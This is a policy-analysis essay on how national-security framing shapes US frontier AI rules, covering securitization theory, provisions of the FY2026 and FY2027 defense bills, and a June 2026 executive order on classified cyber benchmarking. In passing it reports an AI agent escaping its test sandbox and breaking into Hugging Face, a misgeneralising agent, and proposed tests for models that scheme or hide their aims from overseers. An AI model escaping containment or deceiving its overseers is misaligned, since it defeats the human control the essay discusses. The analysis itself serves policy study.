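# How national-security framing narrows the content of frontier AI rules

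## What it means to pass AI rules as national-security measures

Many of the rules that American lawmakers and officials have proposed or issued for the most capable AI systems are national-security measures. National-security framing means justifying a rule by threats to the state and placing it in defense, intelligence or export-control law. Recent examples are the AI provisions in the annual defense bills for fiscal years 2026 and 2027, and an executive order that President Trump issued in June 2026. The order invited developers to show the government certain models before release, with a classified benchmark to determine which models are covered. Such measures tend to pass more easily than general regulation, but critics say the framing limits what the rules contain.

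A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was one when the company launched it in June 2026. A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up, so a foreign intelligence service that stole them could run the model on its own machines.

Misalignment means that a model pursues aims or behaves in ways its developers did not intend. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington defense think tank, describes an agent that researchers trained to reach a coin at the end of an obstacle course. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the far right anyway. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. In a small instance in July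 2026, agent software from OpenAI escaped its closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) connects the incident to new congressional interest in the subject.

### The claim: narrow scope and hidden operation

In its strongest form, the critics' claim is that once sponsors justify a rule by threats to the state, its covered risks (the dangers it names and so requires someone to test for, report or prevent) shrink to what an enemy might do with a model or to it. The rule still covers theft of weights, Chinese access and help with weapons, but it no longer covers discrimination, job loss, harm to children or a model that misbehaves without an enemy's involvement. *AI security has finally become an AI safety concern*, a post on the forum LessWrong, expresses the same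 worry from the technical side, that discussion turns to protecting AI companies from outside actors and people stop asking whether the systems themselves are robust or controllable. Protecting the companies and making their systems controllable require different expertise and remedies, so work on one does little for the other.

Louise Marie Hurel argues in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 commentary for the British defense think tank RUSI, that security framing also moves a rule's operation out of public view. Hurel accepts that frontier AI warrants security attention in some respects and that governments may have good reason to inspect models, but objects that a few officials now decide who may use these models, and when, on criteria that outsiders cannot read. The European Union's AI Office can also demand access to a model and evaluate it, but its powers are set out in published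 articles of the EU's AI Act. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the US administration had still not released its framework for reviewing models by mid-October 2026.

One can hold this second view without opposing the security frame. In *Locked Down*, Anton Leicht regards the securitization of AI as inevitable and the security risks as real, but he fears that securitization will leave frontier AI with the intelligence community or capricious political appointees. Narrow scope and secrecy also make each other worse, because outsiders who cannot see a test cannot point out what it leaves out.

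### Why sponsors choose the security route

The plainest reason to pass AI rules as security measures is that they can go into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defense policy law that Congress treats as must-pass, and so don't have to win a vote as separate bills. Advocates of many kinds use the NDAA this way. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, for example, the Center for American Progress urges Congress to write safety and ethics guardrails into the fiscal 2027 version. Security also appeals across political divides, as Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, argued in The Regulatory Review's *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*. Frazier added that rules aimed at a few dangerous capabilities suit people who want limited government. Frazier regards that narrowness as a merit and would leave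 bias and deceptive media largely to existing law, but finds privacy a harder case because AI can infer facts that people never disclosed. The security argument also favors Washington over the states. Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*, want Congress to be the one to act because the technology is central to national security and foreign relations.

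The executive branch can use its existing security powers without new legislation. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export-control authority to order Anthropic, by letter, to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models. No general AI statute gave any official comparable power over a model already on sale.

### Securitization theory

*Security* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, gave the standard academic account of how an issue becomes a security matter. They treat security as a particular type of politics that can cover economic, social or environmental issues as well as military ones. They argue that when a leader declares something a threat to survival, the declaration itself changes what a government may do, just as saying "I do" at a wedding changes the speaker's situation. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) gives the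 example of road accidents, which kill far more people each year than terrorist attacks. Societies accept the accidents as a fact of life, while terrorism has been used to justify mass surveillance and war.

In securitization theory, a securitizing actor, usually someone in authority, declares that something is under threat and entitled to survive. This "referent object" is often the state, though it can be an industry, a national identity or a species. Until an audience accepts the declaration, the actor has made only a "securitizing move". Acceptance makes possible emergency measures outside the normal rules of politics, such as special powers or the use of force.

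In *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*, Gold (2026) reported that Senator Todd Young, a Republican from Indiana, had warned that AI-enabled attacks could hit hospitals and electric grids. Young is the actor, the hospitals and grids are the referent objects, and the White House is the audience he wanted to persuade. Lutnick's letter is a fair example of an exceptional measure, but a provision in a defense bill is a poor one because Congress votes on it as it votes on other law.

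The theory has more difficulty with audiences. The review article *‘Securitization’ revisited* distinguishes audiences that give moral support from those that give a formal mandate, citing the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003, when Tony Blair had Parliament's agreement but not the public's. It also concedes that scholars have no settled test of when an audience has accepted that something is a threat. Congress is the audience that matters for a defense bill, but it is hard to say whose acceptance counts for an executive order, if anyone's. *Securitization and the Construction of Security* (McDonald 2008) adds that the theory concentrates on leaders' speeches and neglects how bureaucratic routine slowly shapes what security means. This criticism is relevant to AI rules because much of their effect depends on the habits of the agencies that run them.

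Securitization theory alone supports the claim about secrecy better than the claim about scope. It predicts unusual procedures and fewer people involved in decisions, but not a short list of dangers, because the thing said to be under threat can be as large as humanity. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) analyzed twenty-five American texts on AI and found that scientific and technical groups mostly described a threat to humanity. Their examples include the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Someone who presents a misaligned model as a threat to everyone's survival is also securitizing AI. A security frame leads to narrow rules only through further steps, which concern national security in particular.

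### How the frame could narrow a rule

National-security threats usually involve an adversary. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), which offers rubrics for scoring AI policies, defines national security as protection from adversaries who use AI for espionage, cyberwarfare, disinformation and military advantage. It puts direct and indirect harm to people, up to catastrophic system failure, in a separate safety category. ORF Middle East's *AI safety on the chopping block* likewise distinguishes AI safety from AI security by the origin of a risk and the intent behind it. Misalignment fits poorly into adversary-based definitions of security because, as CNAS stresses, it can emerge from ordinary training with no adversary involved. A drafter who starts by identifying adversaries may therefore overlook it.

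The choice of agency could narrow a rule further. Officials test for what they know how to test, and a signals-intelligence agency knows far more about hacking than about hiring discrimination. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found that government bodies described AI differently according to their mandates. They labeled passages of each text by theme and counted the labels. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body, "militarization" made up 10.67% of the labels and "regulation" 3.34%. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the shares were 1.60% and 20.32%. The commission's report also mentioned China 696 times. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it compares two documents from different administrations, and the researchers say politics may explain part of the gap. The counts also cannot show what an agency would test.

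Secrecy then follows from normal practice. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells list it among the exceptional measures that the language of threat is used to justify, whereas the language of risk leads to precautions such as safety margins. Secrecy also has a practical justification, because publishing a threshold for dangerous hacking ability would reveal to an adversary roughly what the government can detect. But once officials classify a threshold, outside researchers cannot argue that it measures the wrong thing.

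None of these steps is inevitable. CNAS, a security think tank, devoted a paper to misalignment, arguing that armed forces cannot rely on systems that pursue the wrong objective. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells observe that loss of control endangers individual states as well as humanity, so a government could treat it as a national threat. They add that a rule to keep model weights from China would also keep them from criminals. National-security rules need not be secret either. In June 2026 the Institute for Law & AI praised the Great American AI Act, a draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, as a serious attempt to address national-security risks in a transparent and democratically legitimate way.

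The same two sponsors show that lawmakers can cite national security as a reason for AI rules and still want to place authority outside the national-security agencies. In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, an announcement from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, Trahan named threats to national security first, ahead of safety and the workforce. Their later FRONTIER Act would give authority to the Commerce Department and independent auditors, on the argument that AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus". *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance* (Fidler and Kristoffersen, 2026), which describes that bill, warns that the word "cybersecurity" can take the place of reasoning about hard policy choices. The choice of who gets authority over a rule may therefore matter more than the sponsor's justification for it.

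### The rival explanation

National-security framing may do very little to narrow AI rules. Industry and partisan opposition could be removing the same content however sponsors label the rules. If so, a law against algorithmic discrimination would fail in the current Congress under any title, and the dangers still covered by security measures are those that no powerful group objects to regulating.

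Much evidence points to opposition of this kind. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported both a lack of consensus and President Trump's continued opposition to regulation. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported on the same September day that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, notes that any bill must survive a veto from an administration that wants light rules. Opposition can also weaken security measures. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026), earlier drafts of the June executive order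 gave the government 90 days of access before release, but the final text gave it 30 and rejected mandatory licensing. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, argue more generally that officials have no settled definition of AI weaponization, which makes security thresholds easy to renegotiate when domestic economic priorities shift.

If the security framing narrows AI rules, laws written without it should cover more kinds of danger, even where companies fought them just as hard. If company opposition is the cause, those laws should have the same gaps. Drafting history also helps distinguish the two explanations, since a danger that was dropped from an early version after lobbying suggests opposition, while one that never appeared suggests framing. Neither test is conclusive, because sponsors who expect a veto may leave a danger out from the start, or may choose the security frame because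 they expect to lose without it, which would make the frame partly a product of the opposition.

### Terms for comparing the cases

Four kinds of danger make the comparison possible.

| Kind of danger | What it includes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Theft and foreign access | Outsiders copying a model's weights, or people in a rival state using the model | A foreign service takes weight files from a company's servers |
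| Weapons-relevant capability | A model's ability to help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | A model helps an untrained person to make a pathogen more transmissible |
| Misalignment and loss of control | A model acting against its developers' intentions, or beyond people's power to direct, correct or stop it | A model copies itself to outside computers without permission |
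| Societal harms | Harms to the public from ordinary use | Discrimination, job loss, surveillance, harm to children |

Some events belong to more than one row. The Hugging Face breach was both a cyberattack and a failure of control. Rules are classified here by what they require someone to examine. A test of hacking ability shows whether a model can break into a network when a tester tells it to, but not whether it would do so unasked. A rule covers misalignment only if it requires someone to examine that second question.

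Three further questions apply to every case. The first is whether the rule binds every frontier developer, only companies that sell to the military, or only the government's own agencies. A voluntary scheme formally binds nobody, though Hurel, writing for RUSI, doubts that a company already in dispute with the government has much freedom to refuse. The second is who decides which models the rule covers and what happens when one fails a test. A legislature can settle both in statute or leave them to a single official. The third is what the public can see. A government may have good reason to withhold test results, but outsiders can judge whether it is testing for the right things only if it publishes its criteria.

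## The annual defense bills for fiscal years 2026 and 2027

Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, traced most successful federal lawmaking on AI since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 to the annual defense bill. The fiscal 2026 version became law on 18 December 2025 and runs to 1,259 pages. The AI provisions in it that address a danger mostly address foreign adversaries, which is consistent with the critics' claim. The provisions are even narrower in whom they bind. Nearly every duty falls on the Pentagon, its contractors or the intelligence agencies, so a developer that sells only to the public can ignore almost all of them.

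### Counting the fiscal 2026 provisions

Published counts of the AI provisions differ. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) count nearly two dozen in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI. Georgetown University's ETO project, which maintains the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, lists 37 AI-related sections. Its list is probably longer because it includes sections only marginally related to AI, such as one that sets up a working group on small drones.

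The table below places each of 21 provisions under the one danger that it most directly requires someone to examine, report or prevent. Fourteen appear in the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), and ETO's summary of eight selected sections adds four. Two more come from AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1007* and *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1086* (2025), and the last comes from Basumallik and colleagues.

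| Danger addressed | Sections | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Theft and foreign access | 1512, 1513, 1515, 1532, 6601, 6604, limits on investment abroad | 7 |
| Weapons-relevant capability | None | 0 |
| Misalignment and loss of control | 1061, 1535 | 2 |
| Societal harms | 6603 | 1 |
| Model quality in general, with no particular danger named | 1533 | 1 |
| No danger (research, adoption or administration) | 224, 245, 914, 1007, 1086, 1531, 1534, 1542, 5301, 6602 | 10 |

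"Theft and foreign access" is a loose label for the seven provisions in that row, which also cover tampering, Chinese models in American government systems and American investment in foreign AI. They are grouped together because each responds to worry about an adversary's reach. Three other placements are open to dispute. Section 1086 directs the Pentagon to revise its policies on technology transfer and foreign disclosure, and could join the seven. Section 1061 concerns human judgment over autonomous weapons, which is only loosely related to control over a frontier model. Section 6603 could go under misalignment, since its testing standards cover safety and trustworthiness as well as fairness. Even if all three were moved, theft and foreign access would still have far more provisions than any other danger.

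None of the 21 provisions requires anyone to test whether a model can assist a cyberattack or the making of a pathogen. This zero for weapons is more surprising, because critics expect a security law to cover a model's ability to help with them. The gap is probably because the NDAA mostly governs what the military buys and uses, whereas the danger comes from models that anyone can use. Section 245 even makes biological data from Pentagon-funded research easier for AI to use, though with tiered access controls on the stored data. The count covers only these 21 provisions, and another provision on AGORA's longer list might include a testing requirement.

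Congress used the defense bill at least as much to spread AI through the government as to guard against it. Nearly half of the provisions mention no danger. Section 1007 promotes using AI to help audit the Pentagon's accounts, section 5301 encourages an AI culture at embassies, and section 1534 sets up a task force on "sandboxes", isolated computing environments where staff can try AI tools without affecting live systems.

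### Theft, tampering and Chinese models

Section 1512 binds only the Department of Defense. It requires the Secretary to write a department-wide policy on the cybersecurity "and associated governance" of AI. The full text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), lists the threats the policy must address, including model tampering, data leaks, the extraction of a model by outsiders, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material that a model reads). All of these are things people do to a model. The policy must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. Congress tied those standards to protection against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation", though they might have opened the way to wider questions.

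Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to draw up a security framework for AI and write the resulting practices into its procurement rules, so that they bind any private company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI for the department. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the framework must cover insider threats, counterfeit parts, poisoned training data, tampering and theft. It applies to source code, training data, model weights and the software developers use to judge whether a system is trustworthy. The Pentagon must give priority to the most capable systems, which hackers are most likely to want, and the strictest requirements must give protection similar to that of the government's own national-security systems.

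Section 1513 is the closest thing in the fiscal 2026 law to a security rule for frontier developers, and it could be demanding for those that sell to the Pentagon. The enacted text covers poisoned data and counterfeit parts in this section, although the Congressional Research Service's summary places them under section 1512. The difference matters because only section 1513 extends to contractors.

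Although the section fits the security frame perfectly, two features weaken it. Congress set no date for the framework or the contractor rules, only for a progress update. It also told the Secretary to weigh the benefit of better security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. That clause looks like a concession to industry, although a department that wants the newest models quickly has its own reasons to favor it.

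Section 1532 bans the Pentagon from using or buying AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek, its affiliate High Flyer, or other covered sources in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Contractors may not use such systems in their Pentagon work either. The Secretary can grant waivers case by case, such as for research or counterterrorism. Section 6604 requires the Director of National Intelligence to write guidelines for removing DeepSeek's models from intelligence systems. Both provisions exclude models based on their origin, regardless of how they behave, so they would not exclude an American model that ignored its operators.

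Section 6601 directs the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) to develop guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by hostile states. The NSA must look for weak points in the cybersecurity and supply chains of AI systems. The guidance by itself does not require companies to do anything. The provision that most directly constrains private conduct outside government contracts lets the Treasury prohibit Americans from investing in certain foreign technologies, including AI systems, and require them to report other investments. Violations carry civil penalties.

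### Assessing models and preparing for general intelligence

Section 1533 creates a team, led by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, to write a standard method for assessing the models the department uses. The method must cover performance, testing procedures, security and compliance with the department's ethical principles for AI, but Congress left the department to decide what results count as passing. The team also writes guidelines for future purchases and sets the level of assessment according to the risk of each use.

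The reference to ethical principles could cover misalignment. Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), a briefing from an organization that tests models for misaligned behavior, identifies "governability" as a cornerstone of those principles. A model is governable if people can disengage or deactivate it when it behaves in unintended ways, so a serious compliance check would include testing whether they can. But the principles belong to the department, which could presumably rewrite them without asking Congress.

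The section also leaves out systems that may matter most. It requires assessments only of "major" systems, those with at least 500 users a year within the department, and excludes systems still in research or testing. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may be available to only a few people. Excluding systems in testing is also awkward because the agents behind the Hugging Face breach were being tested at the time.

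Section 1535 is the only provision specifically aimed at systems more advanced than today's. It sets up a steering committee on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks. The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair the committee. It must propose a policy for evaluating and governing such systems and reducing their risks. It must also forecast how the technology will develop, assess what adversaries are doing and identify guardrails that preserve "appropriate human decision making".

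The section mentions "the capability for humans to override artificial intelligence", but the wording that Apollo Research quotes requires the committee only to assess how override, among other matters, affects commanders. It does not require any system to have an override. The guardrails, too, apply only "to the extent practical". Apollo's summary goes further than the quoted wording, describing the committee's task as ensuring that people can override AI systems if needed.

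The committee also has no dedicated staff or budget, Basumallik and colleagues observe, and only has to meet once every three months, so it might meet three or four times before its report to Congress is due. Its members can delegate the work to subordinates with less authority. They also note that the Pentagon has used such committees effectively before, on software modernization and autonomous systems, and that sustained interest from even a few members of Congress would make this one more likely to succeed.

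### Apollo Research's case for a broader reading

Six days before the bill became law, Apollo Research argued that seven of the bill's provisions (sections 224, 1512, 1513, 1533, 1535, 6601 and 6603) had high potential to advance AI security, including protection against misalignment. If Apollo is right, security framing narrows AI rules much less than critics suppose. Apollo called its reading preliminary, and it has a professional stake because it builds the kind of test it recommends. Its argument is still worth examining because it shows how broadly the bill's wording can be read.

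The rules against tampering in sections 1512 and 1513 would also protect against some misalignment. An outsider or a disloyal employee could poison a model's training data, perhaps with a hidden trigger, so that the model pursues aims its commanders did not intend. As armed forces come to depend on such models, the damage could grow into a loss of control. A test designed to catch planted misbehavior might also catch misbehavior that nobody planted. But the duty covers only misalignment that an adversary causes, as does the duty in section 6601, which concerns theft and sabotage by hostile states. A model that learned the wrong goal in ordinary training, like the coin-seeking agent that CNAS describes, would fall outside all three sections.

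Section 224 allows the Secretary of Defense to set up research institutes on AI for national security, with facilities for testing models before deployment. Apollo suggests that these institutes could study threats from misaligned behavior and build "honey pots", decoy situations that tempt a model to misbehave. However, the section does not require the Secretary to create an institute, or any institute to study misalignment.

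Apollo has a better case with section 6603, which calls for standards for testing the models that intelligence agencies use. According to the Congressional Research Service, the standards must cover nine qualities, including safety, fairness, lawfulness and trustworthiness. Apollo reasonably reads trustworthiness as a close match for reliability and governability, though the officials who write the standards will settle its meaning. The inclusion of fairness also weakens the strongest form of the critics' claim, since Congress put it into intelligence law without apparent difficulty. But the requirement applies only to the agencies' own use of AI, so it would not help a job applicant rejected by a private employer's software.

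Apollo recommends that the Pentagon use section 1533 to test whether models scheme, meaning that they hide their real aims from their overseers, and whether safeguards would hold against a model that did. Officials would run the tests within their existing evaluation process and compare the results with failure rates set in advance. The section authorizes these tests but does not require them.

Of Apollo's seven provisions, only section 1535 recognizably refers to loss of control, and it requires a report. The general wording of sections 1533 and 6603 could cover the danger if officials choose. The remaining four cover it only when an enemy is responsible or when the Secretary decides to fund the research.

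Section 1535 probably mentions override because armed forces have their own reason to care about control. An officer who cannot stop a system is not in command of it. Rules framed around national security can therefore address a model that does not follow a soldier's instructions, but they offer much less protection to a member of the public harmed by the same flaw in a commercial product.

### Deadlines and the Pentagon's preference for speed

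Since so much depends on what officials choose to do, their conduct after December 2025 is important evidence.

| Deadline | Section | What is due |
|---|---|---|
| 17 January 2026 | 1532 | Removal of DeepSeek and other covered AI |
| 1 April 2026 | 1535 | Creation of the steering committee |
| 1 June 2026 | 1533 | Creation of the assessment team |
| 16 June 2026 | 1512 | Department-wide security policy |
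| 16 June 2026 | 1513 | Progress update to Congress |
| 31 August 2026 | 1512 | Report to Congress on current security practices |
| 31 January 2027 | 1535 | Steering committee's report to Congress |
| 1 June 2027 | 1533 | Standard assessment method |
| 1 January 2028 | 1533 | Assessments of all major systems |

Congress gave the Pentagon a month to remove Chinese models and two years to assess its own major systems. The difference partly reflects Congress's priorities, but a good part of it is because removing a named product is much easier than inventing a test. Basumallik and colleagues still worry that the two-year timetable will be too slow for a field in which companies release new frontier models many times a year.

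Little is publicly known about compliance. As of 30 June 2026, three months after the deadline, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public material indicating whether the Pentagon had set up the steering committee. They did not conclude from this that the Pentagon had failed to act, because the law does not require it to announce the committee to Congress or the public. By contrast, Section 1533 requires the department to brief the congressional defense committees within 30 days of major milestones. Reports under Sections 1512 and 1513 also go to congressional committees, but neither section requires publication. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether officials have used the discretion Apollo hoped they would use.

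In a Pentagon AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026, three weeks after the bill became law, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and told the department to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment". If "alignment" has its usual technical meaning there, the department had considered the danger of misalignment and ranked it below the danger of delay. Basumallik and colleagues contrast the memo with section 1513, in which Congress ordered the department to weigh speed against security, and they expect the department to favor speed.

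A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 then gave Hegseth and the intelligence agencies 120 days to update their procurement processes so they could bring in the most advanced models quickly. Basumallik and colleagues could not tell how that review would fit with the purchasing guidelines, which the section 1533 team had much longer to write. If the Pentagon settles its buying practices during the faster review, the team's guidelines may come too late to change them.

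The administration also wanted fast adoption and light regulation elsewhere, and a civilian department under the same president might have made the same choice, so this evidence doesn't show that the security frame is at fault. The memo does show why the choice of agency matters. When a law lets officials decide whether to test for misalignment, its scope in practice depends on their priorities, which this department's leaders had set out in writing.

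Pressure from Congress has so far also tended to focus on adversaries. In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, asked Hegseth in a letter for a staff briefing on plans for the steering committee. Basumallik and colleagues think the committee needs this kind of attention, but the areas of focus Banks suggested concerned AI competition with China rather than human override, which Section 1535 also covers. One letter is weak evidence, but it illustrates how a broad mandate can narrow after enactment without any change to the text.

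### Unclassified notice for autonomous weapons

Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 law is a counterexample to the claim about secrecy. A Pentagon directive requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials normally review such a weapon before formal development and again before deployment, but the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the reviews for an urgent military need. Section 1061 requires the department to notify the congressional defense committees in writing within 30 days of any waiver.

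The notice must be unclassified and must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon or technology, and state how long the waiver should last. Details that need protection can go into a classified annex. The notice goes to the committees and not to the public, but members can discuss the decision in open hearings because the notice is unclassified.

The fiscal 2024 defense bill required a briefing whenever the Pentagon changed the directive, and the fiscal 2025 bill added yearly reports on the autonomous weapons the Pentagon approved and deployed. The department still does not have to tell the committees when a waiver outlasts its expected term. Basumallik and colleagues suggest requiring it to do so.

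The same design would suit tests of frontier models. An agency could state in an unclassified document which dangers it examines and why it considers a model covered, and reserve an annex for the exact scores that would help an attacker. Thresholds may need to stay secret, but section 1061 suggests that the other information does not, since Congress separated the two even for weapons.

### The fiscal 2027 bill

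The fiscal year 2027 bill met more opposition than its "must-pass" reputation suggests. Senate Democrats blocked it on 14 July 2026 over objections to the Iran war (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). The House passed its version that month by 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). As late as mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House text with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version. The Senate dispute was not about AI, but AI rules attached to the defense bill can be delayed by unrelated disputes like this one.

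The House and Senate drafts contained provisions on reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Pentagon, on using AI agents "at scale and speed", and on competition in AI procurement. Incident reporting could widen the range of dangers covered, because reports could include a model's misbehavior even when no adversary was involved, if the final definition of an incident is broad enough. Like most of the fiscal 2026 provisions, however, it would apply inside the department, so it would not cover a similar failure at a developer with no Pentagon contract.

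Some proposals aimed to speed up the military's use of AI. In June Harrigan (2026), a Republican representative from North Carolina, offered an amendment to have the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer coordinate moving AI "into operational use". Speed and incident reporting are compatible in principle, since a department that deploys agents quickly has more need to learn from their failures. But given the January memo, it is unclear which of the two would get the staff and attention.

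The two chambers differed most clearly on autonomous weapons. The House draft would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy, although President Trump's June memorandum had already ordered an update within 90 days. It would also require procedures for identifying the human commanders responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending a system's use of force. The Senate draft would set out the policy in much more detail and put a firmer minimum standard into law. It keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not directly address the existing waiver process, so it is unclear whether waivers would survive. The Senate's approach would limit official discretion the most, because a later secretary could not rewrite a statute as easily as a directive.

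Three export-control bills became the most prominent AI measures in the package. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported in July that the Senate version included Banks's bill on AI chip sales. The Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act were part of the same push, which Beijing condemned as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

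*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes three bills. The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, and others as powerful, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also target Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centers and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for chips shipped abroad. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips, including those of the Dutch company ASML. Negotiators softened its servicing rules to require American permission for servicing restricted tools in China instead of banning it outright.

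Unlike most of the fiscal 2026 provisions, these measures would bind private companies whether or not they hold a Pentagon contract. They would all regulate foreign access to chips and chipmaking equipment, and none would regulate how models behave.

Their history makes it harder to tell whether framing or company opposition explains the narrow rules. A similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, nearly made it into the fiscal 2026 bill, but Nvidia lobbied against it with White House backing and negotiators removed it. At a Senate hearing in December 2026, Banks told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million on the effort. The security label thus did not protect even a measure aimed directly at China. A year later the idea returned in stronger form and won support from both parties, including from Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat. That suggests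 the frame helps a measure recover from defeat when the danger is a foreign rival. This history offers little evidence about misalignment, because neither Apollo Research nor Basumallik and colleagues describe a misalignment duty that lobbyists removed from the fiscal 2026 bill. Judging by the drafting history, the absence of such a duty looks more like a result of framing than of opposition, though sponsors may have left it out because they expected to lose.

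Shortly before Congress passed the fiscal 2026 bill, negotiators also dropped preemption, which would have let federal law override state AI laws. Basumallik and colleagues thought the fiscal 2027 bill might include another attempt. A defense bill with preemption would affect societal harms after all, because it would remove state rules on them without adding federal ones.

The Senate Banking Committee was the last obstacle to the chip measures, and its chairman, Tim Scott, first signaled support on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills. As of 4 December 2026, Congress had not enacted the fiscal 2027 NDAA, and observers expected its leaders to release the compromise text within days.

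## The June 2026 executive order and its unpublished review framework

The defense bills mostly bind the Pentagon and its contractors. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, concerns the companies that build frontier models, whether or not they sell to the military. It invites them to let the government examine a model before release, which is closer to a federal test of commercial frontier AI than anything in the fiscal 2026 defense law. The only danger from models it mentions is their use in cyberattacks. The administration has refused to publish the rules for the examination.

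### Section 3 of the order, step by step

The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to set up the review. The Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security led the work, with the Pentagon acting through the NSA. They had to consult the Commerce Department, which houses the government's civilian standards body, but did not have to follow its advice.

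The review starts with a "classified benchmarking process", a set of secret tests that score a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The NSA's director decides how high a model must score to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting other officials such as the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House. Agencies share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company isn't guaranteed to learn its own model's results.

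The law firm Ropes & Gray called it a significant choice to have an intelligence agency lead the evaluation of commercial products. Civilian agencies typically publish a proposed standard and take comments on it, which they cannot do if the standard is classified. Developers may not know in advance whether a model will cross the threshold. Foreign developers may hesitate to give their models to an American intelligence agency.

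The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the company and the government choose together. Under the order, this window closes when the trusted partners get the model, though press accounts often describe it as a window before public release. Early access is supposed to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. An electric utility, for example, could use the model to find security flaws in its own systems before attackers have a comparable tool.

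The order is much vaguer about what the government should do with its own 30 days. It contains no list of questions for the examiners, no standard that a model must meet, and no procedure for handling a model that alarms them. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer two days and still meet the terms. Read literally, section 3 does more to give defenders a head start than to test whether a model is safe.

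The last clause of section 3 states that the section does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The mandatory NSA review that some lawmakers want would therefore need other legal authority. But the clause does not limit the government's powers outside section 3, including the export-control authority that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic ten days later. Ropes & Gray warned that voluntary schemes with broad participation tend to become expectations that companies cannot safely ignore. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, already saw a "de facto licensing regime".

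### One danger out of many

The rest of the order is also about cybersecurity. Section 2 directs agencies to defend government networks and to set up a clearinghouse where companies and officials coordinate to find and fix software flaws. The White House launched it in July as GOLD EAGLE. Section 4 directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The order's statement of purpose also mentions adversaries' theft of American intellectual property.

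The order does not mention biological or chemical weapons, misaligned models, discrimination or harm to children. Its scope is narrow even for a security measure, since defense officials would recognize AI help with a pathogen as a threat.

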